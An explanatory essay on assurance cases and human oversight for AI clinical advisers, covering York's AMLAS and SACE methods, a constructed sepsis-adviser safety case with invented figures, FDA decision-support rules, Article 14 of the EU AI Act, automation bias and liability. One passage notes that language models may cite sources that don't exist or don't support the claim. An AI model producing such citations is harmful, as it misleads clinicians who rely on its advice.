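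Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram that splits each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly. Safety cases are well established. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) mentions American guidance that requests them from makers of infusion pumps, and international standards that recommend them for road vehicles and railway electronics.

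### From requirement to trained model

A trained model is hard to fit into such a diagram because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York for building the safety case alongside the model. Each of the method's six stages ends with a piece of the argument.

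The first two stages turn a safety requirement for the system into one that developers can test on the model. In the guidance's main example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing. For the model, this means that the box it draws around each person may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The model could also be required to place a feature within five pixels of its true position, to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and to do so in any expected lighting and whatever the person's pose.

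The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data came from a group that was 93.6 per cent male. Labelling also affects results. In one study of eye disease, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. Developers use one set of data to build the model and another to test it as they go, while a third stays hidden from them until verification.

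In the fourth stage, developers train the model and record why they chose it. They also have to consider which errors matter most. On the same set of cases, one eye-disease model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times and a specialist did so 20 times. The fifth stage is independent verification, by testing, mathematical proof or both. A correct proof can still be of little use. For example, proving that a result stays the same when every pixel changes slightly doesn't show how well the model works in rain.

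The last stage puts the model into the system, which has to remain safe when the model makes a mistake. For example, if a detector is right in 80 per cent of images, the car can use the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a model that misses a pedestrian in one will often miss the same pedestrian in all five.

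AMLAS deals with people mainly in its notes. One note advises developers to consider automation bias when they rely on a person for oversight or as a fallback, but notes are only for clarification, and required elements are marked with the word "shall". In another example, the car hands control back to the driver when the light fades. That may be safe, but a safety case for the model can't show that the driver is ready. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that nobody should use AMLAS without other standards for the wider system.

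The method also fits some newer advisers poorly because it focuses on models that developers train once on labelled examples. Penda Health's tool in Nairobi sends its notes to GPT-4o, and Penda can't document how OpenAI chose the training data. Penda could still complete the stages on requirements, verification and deployment, but the data part of its argument would depend on what OpenAI disclosed.

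### From model to whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is York's companion method and covers the system around the model. It updates guidance first issued in 2022, mostly by revising the verification stage. Developers define where and how the system will operate, search for hazardous scenarios, and set out a concept of safe operation. They derive requirements from that concept, check the design, deal with possible failures, plan for operation outside the defined context, and verify the result.

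Several of these stages depend on imagining the right situations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) identifies three stages where SACE needs scenarios: finding hazards, testing the boundary of the operating context, and verification. If nobody writes a scenario in which a tired doctor follows bad advice, the later stages won't include a test for it.

SACE treats a person taking control as operation outside the autonomous context, and requires the developer to show that the transition is safe. This suits a self-driving car with a defined moment of handover better than an advisory system, which hands the decision to a person every time. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) nevertheless gives a clinical support tool as an example of an autonomous system. A developer could apply SACE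 to such a tool, but would have to treat the clinician's response as part of normal operation and write much of that argument herself.

SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. But its activities end before the system enters service, and the guidance leaves managing safety in operation to others. It also assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

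Two documents for road vehicles address some of the same topics. UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts existing car safety standards to AI components and calls for an assurance argument.

| Document | What the case is about | Where people come in | After release |
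|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One trained component | Notes on oversight and fallback | Monitor the assumptions and the model's errors |
| SACE | One autonomous system | Handover at the edge of the operating context | Outside its scope |
| UL 4600 | An autonomous vehicle and its support | Passengers, other road users and maintenance staff | Track indicators tied to claims in the case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in a road vehicle | Mostly through the vehicle standards it builds on | Monitor and update the components |

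UL 4600 is the most useful model for monitoring, because an indicator outside its limit shows which claim is in doubt. But none of the four has a ready-made argument that a person will reject the machine's bad advice. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes a similar gap in existing car standards, which don't fully address conflicting decisions by a driver and a car when the driver's understanding of the road differs from the car's model of it.

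### The York projects and an ambulance service

Projects in York's own programme tended to leave out the same part. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects that the programme had supported. Seven were in health and social care, four were in the car industry, and the rest ranged from shipping to fruit picking. The reviewers noted where each project had taken a human-centred approach, by which they mean studying how people, technology and organisation interact, and judged where such an approach would have helped.

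The reviewers found that only one project, ASSIST, had used a method to understand the wider work system. Several others consulted users or applied hazard analysis to more than the technology. One team developed a framework for predicting how drivers take over from a car and described it as human-centred, but the reviewers disagreed because the project concentrated on the algorithm and its user.

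ASSIST prepared an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The tool, from the Danish company Corti, listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. The researchers watched people at work and interviewed them, using a framework that covers people, tasks, tools, organisation, and the physical and external environment. They drew up a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the tool, and used the findings to recommend how to use the tool.

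A randomised trial of Corti's software in Copenhagen shows why the setting deserved that much attention. Blomberg and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021 that the software alone recognised 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers without alerts. Among calls the software had flagged, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A safety case based only on the software's accuracy would have implied a benefit that the trial didn't confirm. ASSIST's questions about this gap were the right ones, but Preston and colleagues don't report whether its recommendations improved call handling in Wales.

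The general pattern they found is believable, but their count of one in 22 is less certain. They give no scoring rules, so another reader might count differently. Their own table describes a project on managing medicines as one that "focused on the clinical system rather than the technology itself", which sounds like a second example. They also judged the projects in hindsight, and some had set out to solve a narrow technical problem. Sujan and Habli had co-written the study protocol for ASSIST, so the positive example was partly their own work. But Habli also helped write AMLAS and SACE, and the review criticises work done with AMLAS.

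Preston and colleagues want a human-centred assurance framework that would work with both methods. They planned to derive its first requirements from this review and a wider literature survey, then refine them through focus groups and consensus work. The framework would help most if it specified what evidence about people is enough, because the project teams could already have borrowed methods for studying work.

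### A safety case for a sepsis adviser

One project in the review examined the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Festor and colleagues reported in 2022 that its doses were hazardous less often than doctors' doses in three of four predefined situations, and that retraining it with safety constraints improved it further. This is useful evidence about the model, but it comes from past records, in which no doctor had seen the advice. Preston and colleagues say the project could have considered the wider work system at several stages of AMLAS.

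The following outline shows what such a case might contain. It is constructed, with invented figures, and doesn't describe the AI Clinician or any real hospital. A group of hospitals treats 2,000 sepsis patients a year. For each patient, an adviser recommends an opening dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a doctor decides what to prescribe. The top claim is:

*When doctors use version 3 of the adviser on the listed wards, at most 1 patient in 400 receives an unsafe dose because the adviser recommended it.*

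| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | At most 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe | Specialists judge 299 recommendations for past patients and find none unsafe | Specialists may disagree about what is unsafe |
| Interface | The doctor can see how old each test result is, and can change the dose as easily as accept it | Bench tests, and trials with doctors under time pressure | The hospital's record system may display the screen differently |
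| Clinician response | Doctors prescribe at most 25 per cent of the unsafe doses recommended | On simulated night shifts, 40 doctors each receive one unsafe recommendation, and 4 prescribe it | Doctors may be more alert in a simulation |
| Organisation | Staffing, training and supervision stay as they were in the trials | Rotas, training records, and a named doctor who can switch the adviser off | Rotas show planned staffing, which may differ from actual staffing |

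The figures are consistent, though only just. Four doctors out of 40 is 10 per cent, but the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 21 per cent. Multiplying this by the model's limit of 0.01 gives 0.0021, or about 1 patient in 480, again with a combined confidence that may be as low as 90 per cent.

The clinician's response is the weakest part of the safety case. The evidence for it comes from 40 people on one simulated shift, and the response can change even if the software stays the same. The hospitals could rely on it less by having the prescribing system block doses above a fixed limit. If that stopped half of the unsafe recommendations, the top claim would still hold if clinicians accepted up to 50 per cent of the rest. Those would be harder to spot, because a dose can be within the limit and still be wrong for a particular patient.

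The outline covers one hazard. A full case would need further branches for good advice that doctors reject and for treatment that starts late. The hospitals also have to defend the target, which allows five patients a year to receive an unsafe dose on the adviser's recommendation. They could compare it with how often doctors choose unsafe doses now, but York's methods leave that judgement to them.

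### Keeping the case true

A safety case describes a team at one moment. One source of doubt that Burton and McDermid list is whether the argument stays valid as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change. AMLAS requires monitoring of the key assumptions throughout operation, and repeats its deployment stage for every update. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes organising all development around an evolving safety case and doing some of the checking while the system runs. In its example, an underwater vehicle, software can check many of the assumptions, but the sepsis adviser's main assumption is about doctors, and no sensor measures it.

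Updates are the most obvious threat, but their effect on people is easy to miss. Suppose that version 3 of a model recommends ten unsafe doses per 1,000 patients. Doctors accept 5 per cent of the eight that are obviously wrong and 80 per cent of the two that are plausible. On average, 2.0 unsafe doses reach patients, an overall acceptance rate of 20 per cent. Version 4 removes the eight obvious errors. This cuts the model's errors by 80 per cent, but it cuts the unsafe doses that reach patients by only 20 per cent, to 1.6. A developer who kept using the old 20 per cent acceptance rate would predict 0.4. The doctors' response therefore has to be tested again with the new version's errors.

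Other changes come from the hospital. The triggers below are again invented, but a real case would need something as specific.

| Change | Sub-claim in doubt | Trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the adviser | Model, clinician response | Every release, before anyone uses it |
| New laboratory equipment or a different mix of patients | Model | Inputs outside the range of the verification data |
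| Growing trust in the adviser | Clinician response | Doctors prescribe 5 of the last 20 unsafe doses recommended |
| More temporary staff or fewer seniors | Organisation, clinician response | A tenth of shifts in a month fall below the tested staffing |
| Loss of skill | Clinician response | Lower scores in a yearly test without the adviser |
| A near miss of a new kind | Whichever it contradicts | One report |

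The third trigger is slow. If 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe, the hospitals will see about 20 unsafe ones a year, provided that someone finds them all. If doctors have come to accept 30 per cent of unsafe recommendations, which breaks the top claim, there is still about a 24 per cent chance that fewer than five of the 20 will reach patients, so the hospitals could go a year without noticing. Regular simulated cases would reveal the change sooner and wouldn't put patients at risk.

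Near-miss reports help because every unsafe dose that a doctor rejects is evidence about both the adviser and the doctor. The hospitals can make reporting easy by asking for a reason when someone overrules the adviser. But the number of reports is ambiguous, like any count of overrides. It may halve because the adviser has improved or because doctors have stopped noticing its errors. A specialist who hasn't seen the doctors' decisions therefore has to review the recommendations, including those that nobody questioned.

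### Starting where the risk is acceptable

No analysis finds every hazard before a system enters service. Neogi and colleagues therefore propose that electric aircraft with new kinds of teamwork enter service in stages. Operators would begin with public services, such as fighting wildfires or delivering hurricane relief, where the benefits can justify some unknown risk. They would plan their data collection to reveal problems before they led to an accident or even a near miss.

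This is a sensible way to limit harm, but evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. A specialist pilot flying over a forest fire differs from a commercial pilot carrying passengers to a rooftop, and the two might trust the aircraft too much in different situations. Each stage therefore needs its own claim about the people involved.

For the sepsis adviser, the first stage could be what AMLAS calls a shadow deployment, in which the software runs beside the existing system without affecting treatment. This tests the model on current patients but doesn't show how doctors respond, because they don't see the advice. AMLAS also describes a six-month hospital trial of an eye-disease system in which clinicians can overrule any diagnosis they think unsafe. A similar trial of the sepsis adviser would rely on doctors' ability to overrule unsafe advice, which the hospitals still have to demonstrate.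 A pharmacist could check each dose independently during the trial, though doctors may take less care if they know about the check.

Testing on patients alone would also be slow. To show that at most 1 in 400 patients would receive an unsafe dose, the hospitals would need about 1,200 patients without one, which would take four years on a ward with 300 sepsis patients a year. If the developer released a new version every six months, the count would restart each time. Each version would be tested on only 150 patients, enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 50. Staged deployment can catch common problems early, but the hospitals would still need simulations to find rare ones, and they would have a reason to limit how often the adviser changes.

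### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics doubt that writing a safety case makes anyone safer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias, weak guidance on building good arguments, and poor handling of uncertainty among the published objections. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

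The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports her argument. The aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The safety case left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

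Paperwork makes such neglect easier to hide. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for one trained component. Some of this documentation is necessary, because a hospital needs a record of which scanners supplied the data to tell whether a new scanner matters. But a small developer could easily spend its time completing documents instead of watching doctors use the product.

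The usual remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the safety case. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without properly reading the reports. Besides formal independence, the reviewer needs access to the data, time to run her own tests, and a fee that doesn't depend on approval. In the sepsis adviser's simulation, she might choose the unsafe recommendations herself, so that the developer couldn't pick ones that doctors would easily catch.

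A second remedy is to write doubts into the case. SACE marks the points in its argument where the developer has to justify confidence, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further. The writer lists the reasons why each claim might be false and tries to eliminate them one by one. For the claim about doctors' responses, the list might begin:

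- The 40 doctors expected a trick because they knew they were in a simulation.
- The unsafe doses in the trial were easier to spot than those the adviser produces in service.
- Doctors who volunteered are more sceptical of AI than their colleagues.
- After a year of good advice, doctors will check less.

Better trials, with unannounced errors taken from the adviser's own records and doctors chosen at random from the rota, could largely deal with the first three. The fourth will remain when the adviser enters service, and the safety case should record this.

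Some researchers propose calculating an overall level of confidence from such doubts. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway at NASA reviewed the proposed techniques and showed that they can give implausible results. It is safer to keep the fourth doubt written in the safety case, with the date of the next simulation and the name of the doctor who will switch off the adviser if her colleagues fail that simulation.

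## Advice, oversight duties and enforcement

Some hospitals will write a safety case for software that gives advice on sepsis out of prudence, but many will do so only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. Legal requirements often depend on the person who reads the advice. In the United States, the software can fall outside medical device law if a doctor can check the advice herself. In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk system must provide for her oversight as one of several safeguards. Both approaches rely on the doctor noticing when the software is wrong, but neither clearly requires anyone to measure how often she does.

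### When advice isn't a medical device

In 2016 the US Congress excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them and gives many examples. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier in January.

| Criterion | Software that can meet it | Software that fails it |
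|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern of repeated measurements | Uses a single laboratory glucose result | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
| Supports a health professional or gives her recommendations | Ranks treatment options for a doctor | Advises patients, or directs the doctor's judgement |
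| Enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on it | Matches a patient's record to a named guideline | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |

The invented insulin adviser would be a device because it analyses a stream of sensor readings. The sepsis adviser would almost certainly be one too, since doctors use it when a patient needs treatment urgently. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), slides for an FDA briefing, lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device.

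AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, would be a harder case if a company sold it in America. It reads typed notes, advises a professional and usually leaves her time to think. The fourth criterion is the difficult one, because the "basis" of a language model's advice isn't obvious. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that such models fail this criterion. A clinician can't inspect the calculation that produced the answer, and an explanation the model writes afterwards is only more output. The model may also cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim.

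The FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it. The software should also show relevant facts and any missing data for each patient. This is less demanding than providing access to the model's calculation, and a company could do it all for a language model. The paper's point about citations is more troublesome, because a clinician would have to open every source to find a false one.

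The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA still considers such software to fail the third criterion, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tool may therefore recommend one antibiotic instead of a list. Because this is an enforcement policy, the agency could withdraw it without a change in the law.

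The FDA relaxed its guidance after years of complaints. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance thought it added conditions the statute didn't support and discouraged useful software. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* says the FDA rejected a petition against that guidance in January 2025, then loosened some of the same positions a year later. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

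### Whether clinicians review the basis

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device partly because of automation bias, which it says increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information. That is a good reason to regulate urgent advice, but it doesn't show that clinicians who have enough time will check the software's recommendations. The agency says only that developers "may need" usability testing in some cases, so a maker can claim the exemption from device regulation without testing whether clinicians notice a wrong recommendation.

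The most encouraging evidence comes from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Under no time pressure, the doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting requests for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29 per cent of the safe ones.

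These conditions favoured the doctors. Each had settled on a dose before seeing the advice, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told everyone that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. The eye-tracking results, available for 19 of the doctors, are a bigger problem for the FDA's criterion. Doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They probably caught the errors by comparing the advice with their own answer. If so, asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice may protect patients better than giving them an explanation.

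People may fail to notice that an AI is wrong even when they have time and good evidence. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 doctors treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were false, since in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. Although the doctors saw each result immediately, they gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group. Because they followed the label, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, so they had little evidence of how these patients would do without the drug. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the doctors failed to realise this.

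The patients were imaginary and the doctors knew only the label and the outcome. Real practice offers more chances to notice a false label, but its feedback is slower and less reliable. Counts of doctors who agree with wrong advice also need careful interpretation, because some doctors would make the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' first diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47, and the difference could be due to chance.

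### The case for light regulation

Clinicians already use textbooks, guidelines and colleagues' opinions, any of which may be wrong, and the law holds them to a professional standard when they do so. Software that shows them the right guideline differs little from these sources. If the maker must get clearance first, patients are treated in the meantime by clinicians without the tool, who also make mistakes. Small companies may give up. Penda's experience in Nairobi also supports light regulation, because needing approval for every change would have slowed its improvements to the tool it used.

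Device regulation does not guarantee good evidence either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Makers had done no clinical performance study of 24 per cent of them, and only 2 per cent of the investigations were randomised trials. The same article reports that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, which suggests that the lack of validation matters.

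These are good arguments for sparing low-risk advice a long approval process, but weaker ones for requiring no evidence of how users respond, since a trial with a few dozen clinicians and some deliberate errors costs far less than a full clinical study. The rules may change again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that FDA commissioner Martin Makary has announced work on a new framework for AI.

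### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act divides responsibility for the oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

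The provider must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table gives examples for the sepsis adviser.

| The overseer can | What the provider might build | What the hospital might arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | A list of patient groups missing from the tests | Training with patients like its own |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A prompt to enter her own dose first | Practice cases that contain wrong advice |
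| Interpret the output correctly | The age of each test result beside the dose | The same display in its own record system |
| Disregard or override the output | A dose field as easy to change as to accept | Managers who don't penalise disagreement |
| Intervene or stop the system | A switch that restores ordinary prescribing | Someone on every shift who may use it |

The examples in the last two columns would help, but Article 14 doesn't require them. A provider could try to satisfy the second row with a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but a doctor who knows about the bias can still show it on a night shift. ISO and IEC's Guide 51 ranks such information last among ways to reduce risk.

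Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls workload, targets and interruptions. Their criticism is persuasive, though the deployer's duty to provide "support" gives an authority some room to ask about staffing.

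For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in these areas.

### New dates and unfinished standards

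None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date.

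Negotiators moved the dates so that the necessary standards could be ready, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing them in a joint committee. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency. A draft gives providers no legal advantage. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, may help providers in the meantime, but national guidance can't create a presumption of conformity either.

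That presumption applies only if the standard is finished and the European Commission has cited it, and it covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. An authority can overcome the presumption, but it has to show how a provider who follows the standard still breaks the Act.

What Article 14 requires in practice will therefore depend largely on the wording of the standard. If the standard requires only a warning about automation bias, the law will presume that a provider who gives one has done enough. The standard could instead require the provider to produce results from a trial in which doctors receive wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on the bias, which would at least make it harder for providers to rely on a warning alone.

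### From a claim to a certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell the sepsis adviser in Europe after August 2028 and claims that the software recommends a starting dose for a doctor to review. European device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least an intermediate risk class, and in a higher one if a bad decision could cause serious harm. An outside body must therefore assess the adviser, and that requirement makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act.

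The company assembles a technical file with its test results, its risk analysis and its reasons for each oversight measure. A notified body, which is an organisation designated by a national government to do this work, examines the file and audits the company's quality system. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A language model can already pass the device part of this process. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* says the first to do so was Prof Valmed, in 2025, which uses ChatGPT to search guidelines and published literature.

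For most of the uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider assesses its own system and signs the declaration without any outside body taking part. The provider knows the product best and can assess it quickly, but it also profits from a favourable result. The American exemption has the same weakness, since a maker first decides for itself whether its software meets the four criteria.

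Before they buy the adviser, the hospitals can demand more than the law requires: the results of trials that included wrong advice, notice of each new version, access to the logs and the right to insert test cases. These terms can apply before 2028. They can also cover a tool that falls outside American device law, for which the contract may be the only outside check before use. A small clinic has less bargaining power, but a group of clinics or a public health service could negotiate for all its members.

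After the sale, the company must monitor the adviser and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test the product, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

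### The inspector and the night shift

A year later, after a complaint, an inspector visits one of the hospitals on a weekday morning. She finds that the override works, the warning appears, every doctor has a training certificate, and the rota names someone who may switch the adviser off. The hospital could meet all these requirements even if, at 3 a.m., one doctor covers two wards and accepts each recommended dose within seconds.

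Auditors would say that the inspector has checked the control's design but not its operation. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, applies this distinction to AI by separating the stated control, such as a policy that a person reviews every output, from the mechanism that carries it out and from the evidence that the mechanism worked. For human review, the mechanism includes the reviewer's training, information, time and authority. A reviewer who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day may have no real chance to reject any of them, even with full permission to do so.

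Inspectors have good reasons to prefer checking a system's design to checking how doctors oversee it. Two inspectors will agree on whether a warning is on the screen, and their finding will survive an appeal. Oversight on a night shift varies with the doctor and the workload, and the doctor is likely to be more careful while an inspector is watching.

Watching doctors at work would also take too long. The hospitals in the earlier example treat 2,000 sepsis patients a year. If a third arrive at night and 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe, night doctors across the whole group would receive an unsafe recommendation about once every 55 nights. The inspector would have to watch every ward for about that long to see how one doctor responds.

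Approval logs help an inspector a little. If they show that doctors spend 40 seconds on each recommendation by day and four seconds at night, she has a reason to look further. But an approval in a log shows only that someone clicked. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, mentions a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A log of their work would presumably have shown a human grade each time.

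A better inspection would test the doctors' response directly. In their safety case, the hospitals claim that doctors prescribe at most 25 per cent of the unsafe doses recommended. The inspector could give each of 40 night doctors a fictional patient and an unsafe dose recommendation, and pass the hospitals if no more than five doctors prescribe the dose. If doctors accepted more than 25 per cent of unsafe recommendations, the hospitals would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. If doctors accepted 10 per cent, the hospitals would pass about 79 per cent of the time and could ask for a larger test if they failed.

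A group of hospitals can afford forty simulated cases. The larger obstacle is legal. Article 14 sets no pass mark, so the hospitals could object that the inspector had invented one. She avoids this objection if the 25 per cent figure comes from the hospitals' own safety case. Otherwise, she would have to argue about what "effectively" means.

### Presence and involvement

In Britain, the law on automated decisions also depends on what the person does. Data protection law gives people special safeguards against significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation could try to avoid those safeguards by having an employee approve whatever the software decides.

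Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected that approach in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee said a person's mere presence is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". The reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

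The committee is right, and policy research supports its view. Crick cites a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that such policies often assume abilities that the evidence suggests people don't reliably have, and may give false reassurance about a flawed system.

The committee's report recommends an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but it doesn't change the law. Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

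### Who takes the blame

When oversight fails, people tend to look first at the person who was supposed to intervene. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but the human operator takes the blame and so protects the company and the reputation of its technology. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

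The Uber crash in Arizona had a similar outcome. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

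The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she was not blameless. Operators may also check less if they face no consequences. But punishing her did not change the arrangement that left one person watching a mostly uneventful road for hours, and another operator could have failed in the same way.

Article 14 could make this worse by ensuring that every high-risk system has an overseer to blame. *Better together*, an article on fairness and human oversight in the Act, lists accountability among the reasons people give for oversight, since a person can be legally liable and an AI system can't. That reasoning is sound only if the overseer had a real chance to prevent the harm. Otherwise the law makes it easy to hold someone responsible without making the system safer.

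Patients can also sue for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, though she must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If a doctor's mistake also contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. This weakens the manufacturer's defence that its software only advises. However, the directive doesn't protect doctors from their employers, professional regulators or prosecutors, and the manufacturer can still argue that software isn't defective just because it sometimes gives wrong advice.

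### Dividing the duties

A fairer division would give each party responsibility for what it can change. The version below is for the sepsis adviser.

| | Controls | Should have to | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The advice, the display and each update | Measure how doctors respond to the adviser's real errors, and repeat this for new versions | Errors that most trained doctors would miss |
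| Hospital | Staffing, training, targets and local settings | Keep conditions within those of the trials, test night shifts and protect doctors who disagree | Oversight that the workload made impossible |
| Doctor | Her own attention and judgement | Use the adviser for its stated purpose, form her own view where time allows and report errors | Carelessness that most colleagues would have avoided |

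The test results make it harder for the three responsible parties to blame one another, a problem lawyers will raise. Suppose a doctor prescribes an unsafe dose and a patient dies. If 30 of 40 colleagues prescribe a similar dose in a simulation of the same shift, she was probably no more careless than they were, and investigators should turn to the maker and the hospital. If only one of the 40 does, she is more likely to have been careless. Accident investigators use a similar method, the substitution test, in which they ask whether a comparable person in the same position would have done the same.

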